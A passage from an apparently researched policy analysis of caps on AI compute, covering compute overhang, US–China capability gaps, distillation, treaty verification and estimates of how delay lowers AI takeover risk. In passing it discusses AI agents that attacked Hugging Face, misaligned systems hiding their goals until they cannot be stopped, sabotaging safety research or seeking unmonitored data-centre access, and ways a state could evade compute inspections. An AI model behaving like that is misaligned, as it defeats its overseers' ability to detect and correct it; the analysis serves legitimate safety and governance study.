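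Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the dangers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, includes a plan for delaying superintelligence, called Plan A. In the online discussion of the scenario, one commenter wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that such limits on speech would probably hurt the public's ability to assess AI risks, though he was open to them if governments could reduce the harm. Another commenter pointed out that if a very efficient algorithm were found, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret.

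Plan A would require companies to publish their research, and an international consortium would decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. A company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has less to gain from making one. But anyone who broke the agreement could use the banned methods without having to invent them.

Even partly successful research restrictions would have some value. If they halved the logarithmic rate of efficiency growth, every figure in the table above would double.

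### Compute overhang

If a cap ends, the delay it caused may eventually disappear. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models of progress after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause delays every later capability by three years. In the other, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been, and the delay disappears. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two.

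The argument for catching up after a cap ends is that chips accumulate while it is in force. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run were suddenly lifted, a company with a million H100s could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than 3,000 times the old limit. Methods developed during the cap would add to the jump, and those that benefit most from scale would add the most.

But a company learns from each increase in the size of its training runs. If it skipped several increases, it would probably waste some compute, and methods that worked in small runs might fail in a huge one. AI Impacts adds that better models normally bring in revenue, investment and talent, which support the next increase. A capped industry would have less of all three and might own fewer chips when the cap ended.

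In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for other technologies that had leapt forward after a pause and concluded that there were none. A discussion of the paper turned up one possible exception. Warship tonnage seems to show an overhang for the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps for the Italian navy, but not for those of the other great powers. This history is only weak evidence against full catch-up, because few technologies have had a comparable pause while their main input kept growing.

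The design of the cap matters at least as much as the history. A limit on training runs lets companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and they could use those chips to train larger models once the cap ends. A limit on chip production would leave them fewer chips for this. An overhang does little harm while the cap holds, or if governments lift it gradually. It is dangerous if the cap ends suddenly, whether through repeal, a court ruling, or a government's alarm about a foreign rival, because companies would then rush through the capability levels at which researchers most need time.

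### Destroying compute if an agreement breaks

Plan A would create a very large overhang on purpose. The United States and China would stop most software progress around 2030 but keep building chips, because larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that do not. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

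The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day. Those figures extend the fivefold estimate across a 10,000-fold change in compute, far beyond anything researchers have observed. Some experiments also take time no matter how many chips are available. Even a much smaller speedup could still leave governments too little time to react.

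Plan A relies on what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to discourage cheating. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. If either government detected a violation, it would withdraw permission and destroy the other's data centres.

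Forethought doubts that this would work. A cheating country might finish, or copy its new model to a safe place, before anyone noticed. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend the buildings. Forethought worries most that the other side would choose not to attack. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both countries from striking, but this agreement depends on a country being willing to strike and lose its own data centres in return. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy.

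In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo sees it as a strength that both countries have more to lose from ending the agreement each year it lasts. That gives each a reason not to cheat, but it also gives the victim of cheating a reason not to retaliate, and a potential cheater would know this. Forethought suggests letting AI systems order the retaliatory attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

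Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they found software progress more dangerous, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips already in use. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that safer, more readable models may need the extra compute.

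Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would leave existing chips running under inspection but let its Executive Council limit annual chip production, so that no country could build up enough spare capacity to break out of the treaty quickly. They also considered dismantling the chips and the factories. A country that wanted to defect might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the AI services it already has.

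## Allowing for countries and developers outside the cap

The delays estimated so far assume that a cap binds every developer that could build a dangerous model. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, the closest competitors to those in the United States. If only American companies slowed down, the extra time would run out when a Chinese developer reached the dangerous level:

useful delay = min(D, G)

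D is how long the cap delays American developers in reaching a given level of capability. G is how long after the original American date a developer outside the cap would reach that level. If D is 24 months and G is 12, a Chinese company reaches the level first, 12 months later than American developers would have without the cap, and a stricter cap would not lengthen that delay.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

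Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch's capability index, American models rose from 147 in July 2025 (Grok 4) to 154 in November (Gemini 3 Pro). DeepSeek's December model, meanwhile, scored slightly lower than one Alibaba released in July.

The gap seems to have narrowed and then widened in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which put the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could reach nine months, because the US had tightened its rules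 on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

Epoch dates models from their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. This matters because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that built it before its release.

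However, G differs from today's lag, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from a slower leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that come from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research.

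### How much depends on American models

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is probably the most important factor for developers outside the cap. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites an Anthropic report that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. American companies now spend over half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, and a follower can copy the resulting skills without doing most of that training.

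The Hindustan Times article also describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The experiment shows that distillation can improve a small model a great deal, but matching a frontier model takes far more data. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer. Distillation also leaves Chinese companies' own chips free for other work, because American computers generate the data.

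The most detailed estimate of G comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank. As ChinaTalk explains it, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, leaving a lag of 6.5 months, which is close to the observed one.

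80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This follows from the same conversion. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, a fourfold advantage is worth half that, or 6.5 months, because 16 is 4 × 4.

The conversion implies that 13 months of progress equals a 16-fold increase in compute, or about 13-fold a year, which is close to the usual estimate of 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute. But if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as Ho's best guess for efficiency implies, the same chip advantage equals only 8.5 months of progress.

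A bigger problem is deciding which compute gap to use. An older forecast by the AI Futures Project put the US share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national ratio at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The table converts four of these ratios into months at IFP's rate.

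| What is compared | American advantage | Implied lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories (Parrack) | 3.5× | 5.9 |
| Countries, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 5× | 7.5 |
| Countries, 2026 (Parrack) | 9× | 10.3 |
| Leading companies (IFP) | 16× | 13.0 |

The first row may well be the right one, because a single laboratory trains each frontier model. If so, compute alone explains nearly all of the observed lag, and distillation makes little difference. Chinese companies would be only about six or seven months behind even without American models to learn from, and G would be about half of IFP's figure.

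The higher figure has less independent support than one might infer from the number of reports. The 80,000 Hours article relies on IFP. Saif Khan, who estimates in the Hindustan Times article that the lag could almost double without distillation, has also written about AI policy for IFP. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the US halted with a lead of four to eight months, China would take about a year to catch up. They do not derive the year from a compute ratio, but they rely on the same mechanism, since they think much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms.

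ChinaTalk thinks IFP's estimate of China's reliance on the US is slightly too low, because distillation is only one way to benefit from following the US. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for the simulated tasks they use in reinforcement learning. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely months later, at far lower prices. Followers also avoid testing ideas that have already failed. Overall, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US.

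G also depends on how far the dangerous level is above the models that exist when the cap begins. If American companies stopped today, Chinese developers could still learn from the models already on sale, so they might match those models in not much more than the usual seven months. They would get less and less help as they moved beyond them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese news report on ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the report, he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead.

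If G is seven to 14 months, a moderate American cap could use up all the useful delay. For example, Larsen and Dean's 15 percent limit would delay American developers by about 12 to 14 months on the earlier estimates. American and Chinese developers would then reach the dangerous level at about the same time if G is 14 months, but a Chinese developer would get there several months earlier if G is seven.

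### Keeping more of the lead

American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects some distillers to get around them. ChinaTalk thinks coding will be especially hard to protect, because customers need to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. A Chinese company can learn from these even if the model's reasoning stays hidden.

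If the defences work, China's lag should grow towards IFP's 13 months with or without a cap. Slowing American research would then deprive Chinese companies of little more, so adding its effect to that of the defences would count the same benefit twice.

American companies could also hold new models back for longer. If they waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap in capabilities and perhaps widen it. A release delay could accompany a cap, but it cannot replace one if the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model, because it does not slow research inside the company.

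Security matters for the same reason. A lead is worth little if China can steal the finished model, and Parrack notes that American laboratories are not on track to protect their models against a state. Lifland and colleagues suggest that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead at superhuman levels than racing would. This requires companies to use the time for security, which a compute cap alone does not make them do.

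Lifland and colleagues would have the US speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The US government would therefore need a good measure of Chinese capabilities. It can test models that Chinese companies release, but a secret national project might release nothing. If the US did speed up, American companies would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, when the cap was supposed to give them time.

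### The argument from America's compute lead

Parrack thinks the US has room to slow down because its main advantage is in compute, where it is years ahead, rather than in research, where it is only a few months ahead. His argument covers both the speed of research and the use of finished models.

He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the increase in compute because experiments and automated researchers working in parallel partly duplicate or wait for each other's work. His figure matches the exponent of 0.5 used earlier for how strongly research responds to compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. An American laboratory could therefore give up some compute and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart.

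If the Chinese laboratory used half its compute for research, the American one could match it with 14 percent of its own (0.5/3.5). Larsen and Dean's 15 percent would be just enough. The 5 percent that Lifland and colleagues would leave for private capability research would give the American laboratory about a third as much research compute as the Chinese one, so its research would go about 0.6 times as fast.

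However, the American lead would shrink if the American laboratory only matched China's research compute. Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies when both laboratories have equally capable models. A laboratory that is ahead has already found the easier improvements, so with equal compute it should progress more slowly than the one behind it. How quickly the lead shrank would depend on how fast ideas are getting harder to find. Parrack also suggests giving research twice China's compute. In this example that would take 29 percent of the American laboratory's compute, which would allow a much smaller slowdown.

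The other part of his argument is that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run nine times as many copies of them, in business or in defence. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Many defensive systems could then respond to each Chinese attack.

This is a good argument against the fear that a small Chinese lead would mean immediate defeat, but it is much weaker when the danger is loss of control. If a Chinese developer built a system that escaped, having more copies of a less capable American model might help contain it, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Having more copies would also matter less if one country's models became far more capable than the other's.

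Parrack also suggests that a slower pace might not delay US progress at all. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which a steadier approach might have avoided. But if careful development reached the dangerous level just as early, D would be zero. The benefit would then have to come from fewer accidents during development or from better security, and rules about safety and security might achieve both more directly than a compute cap.

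### How the compute gap could close

China could concentrate its chips in one project. On Parrack's figures, a project with all of China's compute would overtake the leading American laboratory if the leading Chinese laboratory currently has less than 29 percent (1/3.5) of that compute. In its forecast for 2026 and 2027, the AI Futures Project imagined China putting two-thirds of its compute into a single effort. That effort had 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. A 15 percent cap on capability research would more than eliminate the American company's advantage of 1.5 to two times as much compute.

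The US could also pool its compute, but it would have to merge competing companies' work, or at least share their chips, while a cap was supposed to be slowing that work down. No single American developer can currently use all the US compute counted in Parrack's nine-to-one ratio.

Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* gives another reason not to rely on national totals. A country with fewer chips can train fewer models and serve fewer customers, but it can still do one very large training run. He reports that Huawei, in breach of American export rules, obtained enough chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the equivalent of about a million H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, that many chips could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two weeks. In practice, Huawei's chips are harder to use in such large groups, and developing a frontier model takes many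 experiments as well as the final run.

The gap also depends on export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the US could cut off all the chips that China buys, smuggles and rents, Parrack's ratio would rise from 9:1 to 27:1. If looser controls let China double its compute, the ratio would fall to 4.5:1.

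Better enforcement seems to work. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia started requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But an American cap would increase the pressure to export chips, since chipmakers would look for new customers if American laboratories bought less. A cap on the share of compute used for research would create less pressure than a cap on total compute, because laboratories could still use new chips to serve their users.

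China's own chip production looks like a slower threat. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The AI Futures Project expected significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if export controls stayed weak, and in the late 2030s if governments enforced them strictly and extended them to chipmaking equipment. An American cap of a year or two would probably end before then, but one meant to last a decade would not.

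### The case against stopping

American opponents of a slowdown mainly fear that China will take the lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that "every month counts" because the US is only six to nine months ahead. 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which seems inconsistent with that argument, since more chips would help China catch up.

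Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper helps explain why Amodei wants a slower pace but not a pause. In it, Anthropic argues that the country with the best AI will set the rules for everyone else, and that the Chinese government could use such AI to automate surveillance, repression and warfare. Anthropic also warns that a close race would lead companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to require them. It estimates that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls and stopped distillation.

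A lead of 12 to 24 months would give the US more time to slow down, if it chose to use the lead that way. A country that never did so would get the political benefits Anthropic describes but no extra time for safety research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the lead partly for this purpose. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, and they oppose measures that systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

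Whether losing the lead would increase existential risk depends on how careful Chinese developers are. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

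These findings suggest that American companies are better at preventing misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about who could keep control of a far more capable system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. It is still reasonable to worry that a Chinese developer in the lead would be less careful, in which case a unilateral cap with D greater than G could raise the probability of catastrophe. This worry does not apply if D is smaller than G, because an American company would still reach the dangerous level first, only later.

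### A cap that both countries accept

If China also accepted a cap, its lag would no longer limit the delay. Lifland and colleagues think domestic action could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. The US could act first. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants to keep control of AI, and American officials would learn how to enforce a cap before they had to negotiate one.

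An agreement between the two countries would not be enough on its own. Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia and Europe, so the countries that host large data centres would have to report who uses them and for what. The agreement also could not recall open-weight models. People with a modest number of chips could keep training these models for new tasks, though they could not easily turn one into a much stronger general model.

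Each government would need to be confident that it knew where nearly all the AI chips were, that the declared chips were being used only for permitted work, and that the other side had no significant hidden facilities. Lifland and colleagues call chips outside the agreement "dark compute".

The less compute a dangerous model takes, the more complete the inventory has to be. Suppose the final training run takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's, and accounts for a tenth of the developer's research compute. To do all the research and training in a year, a secret project would need about four million H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. Inspectors could hardly miss that many, which is a fifth of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips. A project that already knew how to build the model would need only the final run, which it could do in a year with about 400,000 chips,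 or 2 percent of the world's total.

This margin would shrink as algorithms improved, the problem Barnett raises in *The Closing Window*. If efficiency tripled every year, the full project would need about 440,000 chips after two years and 49,000 after four. By that point, the final run alone would need about 5,000, or 0.025 percent of today's stock. The chips Huawei obtained through TSMC equaled about 5 percent of that stock, so an inventory error of the same size could hide far more chips than the full project would need.

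A secret project might not benefit from all the new methods, especially if an agreement also slowed published research. Its managers would have to build and power the facility without being noticed, and recruit researchers who would keep it secret. But an agreement still needs its most accurate chip inventory in its later years, when chips have had the most time to go missing.

### Checking what the declared chips do

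Lifland and colleagues think auditors with access to a company's staff and systems, backed by legal penalties, would be enough to enforce a cap in one country. AI systems might do some of the checking, and their operators could delete the systems' memories afterwards to protect trade secrets.

Software could strengthen these checks. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program is running. A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its data or code. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to find such measures hard to defeat without physically tampering with their own data centres.

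A government is a more dangerous adversary, because it controls the buildings and may be able to tamper with the equipment before it arrives. An international agreement would therefore need checks in the hardware. One proposal is to install network taps, which copy some of the traffic between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Inspectors would have to do this without reading customers' private data or learning the details of the models.

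Another option is to modify data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange information constantly, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would make large runs impractical while leaving most services working. Lifland and colleagues think this kind of modification is especially worth preparing because it could make an agreement cheaper and quicker to set up.

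The growth of reinforcement learning weakens the distinction. Much of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is the same operation as answering a customer's request. A data centre with slow connections could therefore generate large amounts of training data, even if a company could not use the data to train a bigger model until the agreement ended.

These methods are not ready for an agreement between rival states. Lifland and colleagues say that without preparation each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither could prove what its chips were doing. Such a shutdown would raise the yearly loss L in the decision rule well above its level under a cap that leaves existing services running. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and agree on guidelines for managing rapid growth in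 capabilities. This work would keep a joint cap possible even for governments that do not yet want one.

### Limiting chip production

Governments could also stop the production of chips that can train large models. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70 percent of the capacity at the end of any year is less than a year old. Two years after a halt, the world would have about an eleventh of the compute it would otherwise have had.

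A halt to chip production would be easier to verify than a limit on chip use, because inspectors would watch a small number of factories instead of every data centre. It would also keep the stock of hidden chips from growing much, and that stock would shrink as old chips failed.

But a halt would not remove existing chips. Twenty million of them are more than enough for training runs far larger than any so far, so governments would still have to monitor how people use them. Scher and colleagues therefore treat production limits as an addition to their training limits.

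Unlike a cap on research, a halt would also stop growth in the compute available for medicine, business and other uses. Governments could try to exempt chips designed only to run models. But those chips perform the same basic operations as training chips, so designers would have to limit their memory or connections, and inspectors would need to be sure that nobody could undo those limits.

China might have the strongest objection to a freeze on production. On Parrack's estimate, a freeze would leave the US with nine times as much AI compute as China, and it would end China's attempt to build a competitive chip industry. The US would probably have to offer something in return for China's agreement, such as access to American computing services or a reduction in its own stock of compute. But the US would give up far more production in absolute terms, since it makes about 50 times as much AI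 compute as China, and its chip companies would lose their largest source of revenue.

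## Turning a delay into a change in existential risk

A cap that delays dangerous AI reduces the probability of catastrophe only if people use the extra time well. In the decision rule, D is the delay in years and p₀ − p₁ is the resulting fall in risk. Nobody can measure that fall, because nobody has built an AI system capable of taking over the world. The available figures are personal estimates, mostly from people who already favour slowing down.

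### Estimates of how much time helps

For *AI 2040*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compared several courses the US could take from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the median estimates behind the table. Takeoff here means the time between the full automation of coding and the first AI capable of taking over.

| US policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of AI takeover |
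|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation and export controls | 1.5 years | 55% |
| Sabotage of Chinese AI projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified slowdown agreed with China | 6 years | 28% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that the agreement is much better than the other options. The policies also differ in more than speed. When a company uses part of its lead for safety work, takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer, but the risk falls by 15 percentage points. Five weeks can hardly explain that drop, so most of it must come from the safety work.

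Takeoff is 4.5 years longer under the agreement than under domestic regulation, and the risk is 27 percentage points lower, or about six points for each added year. Some of that reduction probably comes from the agreement's other terms, such as open publication of AI research. A cap that slowed companies down without changing what they worked on might reduce the risk much less.

The length of takeoff also differs from D. In the scenario, the agreement postpones superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The risk is 47 points lower than in a race, or a little under five points for each year of delay.

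Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, had made his own estimates a year earlier in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). He put the chance of takeover at 7 percent if international cooperation allowed ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if companies made almost no effort. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under the agreement. Three colleagues who broadly support the same policy put the remaining risk at 7, 15 and 28 percent.

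### What people could do with the time

Supporters of a cap mainly want time for alignment research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI systems will have to do much of this research because human researchers are scarce and slow. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks humans working alone would probably not solve alignment even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each as able as a human expert and 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years.

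The AI systems doing safety research would have to be aligned themselves. A misaligned one could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its goals. A badly designed cap could also hold back automated safety research, because it needs capable models and a lot of inference.

Anthropic researchers argued in 2025 that existing techniques can probably align early human-level AI, at least under ideal circumstances. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. The researchers also thought that ordinary attempts could plausibly fail, and that no theory would soon predict which ones. If they are right, developers need time to test each model and retrain it if it fails more than they need time for a scientific breakthrough.

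Security against theft is easier to plan for, because companies already know many ways to protect their data centres. Lifland and colleagues warn that without better security, China might obtain superhuman AI soon after the US built it. A delay would help if companies tightened their security before training such a model, because later improvements could not recover a stolen copy.

Governments could use the delay to set up independent auditors and write safety rules. Companies could improve a lot even without new ideas. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest overall, at 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59 percent.

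But governments can also waste years. The same essay gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to obtain the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. Experts have long recommended screening and the American government's AI action plan mentions it, but the US still does not require it. Delaying AI by two years would do little for regulation if legislators were just as slow to act.

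A slower pace would also give companies more time to learn from accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could study what they had done and change its training and monitoring before building a stronger model. Companies have also begun sharing information with METR for its reports on frontier risk, which lets others learn from such cases.

Kokotajlo objects that the worst failures may stay hidden. A capable misaligned system might realise that its developers would retrain it if they knew its goals, and behave well until they could no longer stop it. Researchers would then learn from incidents about the systems that misbehave openly, and be falsely reassured about the others. Learning from accidents is therefore most useful for failures that are visible and survivable.

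Finally, a cap could slow progress through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. Without a cap, a company might finish a much stronger model before it had understood the last one. Kokotajlo expects developers will need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design. Lifland and colleagues want companies to have plans ready for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre.

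The extra months help only if companies act on what they find during that time. If each new model is equally risky however long its developer waits, the delay postpones the danger without reducing it.

### Early and late delay

Lifland and colleagues would rather gain time late in takeoff, but a constant limit on the share of compute used for research gains most of it early. Suppose that takeoff without the limit has three stages, which last 12 months, four months and one month as progress accelerates. If the limit makes every stage three times as long, the total delay is almost three years, with 24 months added to the first stage, eight to the second and only two to the last, when the models are most dangerous.

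In their modelling, their proposed ban on using any model less than nine months old for AI research allows faster progress than the compute limits while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong. Their preferred policy, a limit on the estimated risk from each company, could do this more directly.

To show how a risk limit might work, the group uses hypothetical numbers. It assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and end with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Assessors put the chance of takeover at 75 percent at full speed, and at about 40 percent under a strong risk-based regime that still kept the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the 40 percent figure would allow each one an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

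If each of n companies has a monthly risk m over T months, and the risks are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿᵀ

With m = 0.01 and n = 3, the total risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months. If the regime stretched takeoff to 30 months and each company still used its full monthly allowance, the total would be about 60 percent. To keep it at 40 percent, regulators would have to lower the monthly limit to just under 0.6 percent. A longer takeoff therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the time increases.

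Even 1 percent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But it thinks companies may struggle to stay below 1 percent a month during an intelligence explosion.

There are still good reasons to start early. A government that planned to act at the last moment might change its mind, or recognise the moment too late. If security is poor but improving, moving slowly at first would also give China less to steal. Auditors could practise while mistakes would still do relatively little harm.

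An early delay might also slow the later stages. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* suggests that if human-level AI arrived much later, takeoff would probably be slower, society would have more experience with AI, and the safety community would be better prepared. But Forethought considers late arrival for any reason, and a world with a cap might differ because chips and talent could accumulate while the cap is in force. Forethought also warns that the centre of AI development might have moved to China by then.

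The AI Futures group is confident that an aggressive slowdown should begin by roughly the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting the slowdown today would clearly be good, while others expect that to be neutral or only slightly beneficial. They all support a moderate trial now.

### How long a delay would have to be

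Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a halt to begin soon and last a long time. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that plans to race ahead of China leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. He adds that nobody knows which level of capability would be fatal, and compares AI companies to someone driving towards a cliff in fog, who should brake well before seeing the edge.

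MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment, and that humanity should use a halt to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might eventually be quicker, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a delay of one or two years achieves little unless governments use it to arrange a much longer one.

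Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI is also pessimistic about research. He writes in the online magazine Persuasion that no technical solution is in sight, and that even if one scientist found one, other companies could still go ahead without it. He therefore wants an international ban on superintelligence, imposed before better algorithms and chips make a secret project too small to detect.

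The longest delays are also the hardest to maintain, which is a problem for MIRI's position. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades when governments have no reliable way to verify algorithmic research. If he is right, a plan that needs decades would probably fail partway, and the years it gained would be wasted unless someone had used them for alignment research.

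Carlsmith's own case for restraint concerns shorter delays. He expects the first years of a delay to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries then. He also wants restraint to work in stages. Before each stage, a developer would have to meet a safety standard, and officials would weigh the benefits of waiting longer against the drawbacks.

One drawback of a delay is longer exposure to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts these at about 0.1 percent a year. A ten-year delay would add about one percentage point to the total risk, so each year of delay would have to cut AI risk by at least 0.1 points to offset this. Allowing for people who die while waiting for better medicine could raise the required cut to nearly one point a year. He thinks a delay could easily meet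 this requirement for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

Lifland's and Greenblatt's figures imply reductions several times larger than that. But they are based on a 75 percent chance of takeover, which people who expect little catastrophic risk would reject. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent.

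If the chance of catastrophe without a cap is 1 percent, a five-year delay can reduce it by at most 1 point, or 0.2 points per year of delay. If safety research halved the risk in that time, the reduction would be 0.1 points a year, only enough to offset Carlsmith's figure for other existential risks. He criticises supporters of restraint who treat it as obviously worthwhile even when the risk is this low, without asking how fast the risk would fall.

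People who start from a low estimate can still think alignment research is useful. They may think developers will do enough of it anyway, or that a dangerous system would give plenty of warning. Kokotajlo's point about hidden failures responds to the second belief, but it cannot show how likely such failures are.

### Whether training scale indicates danger

Delaying the training of large models is useful only if large models are the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler defend the link between size and danger with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to have better general capabilities, including harmful ones such as hacking. People also rely more on a capable model, so its failures do more damage.

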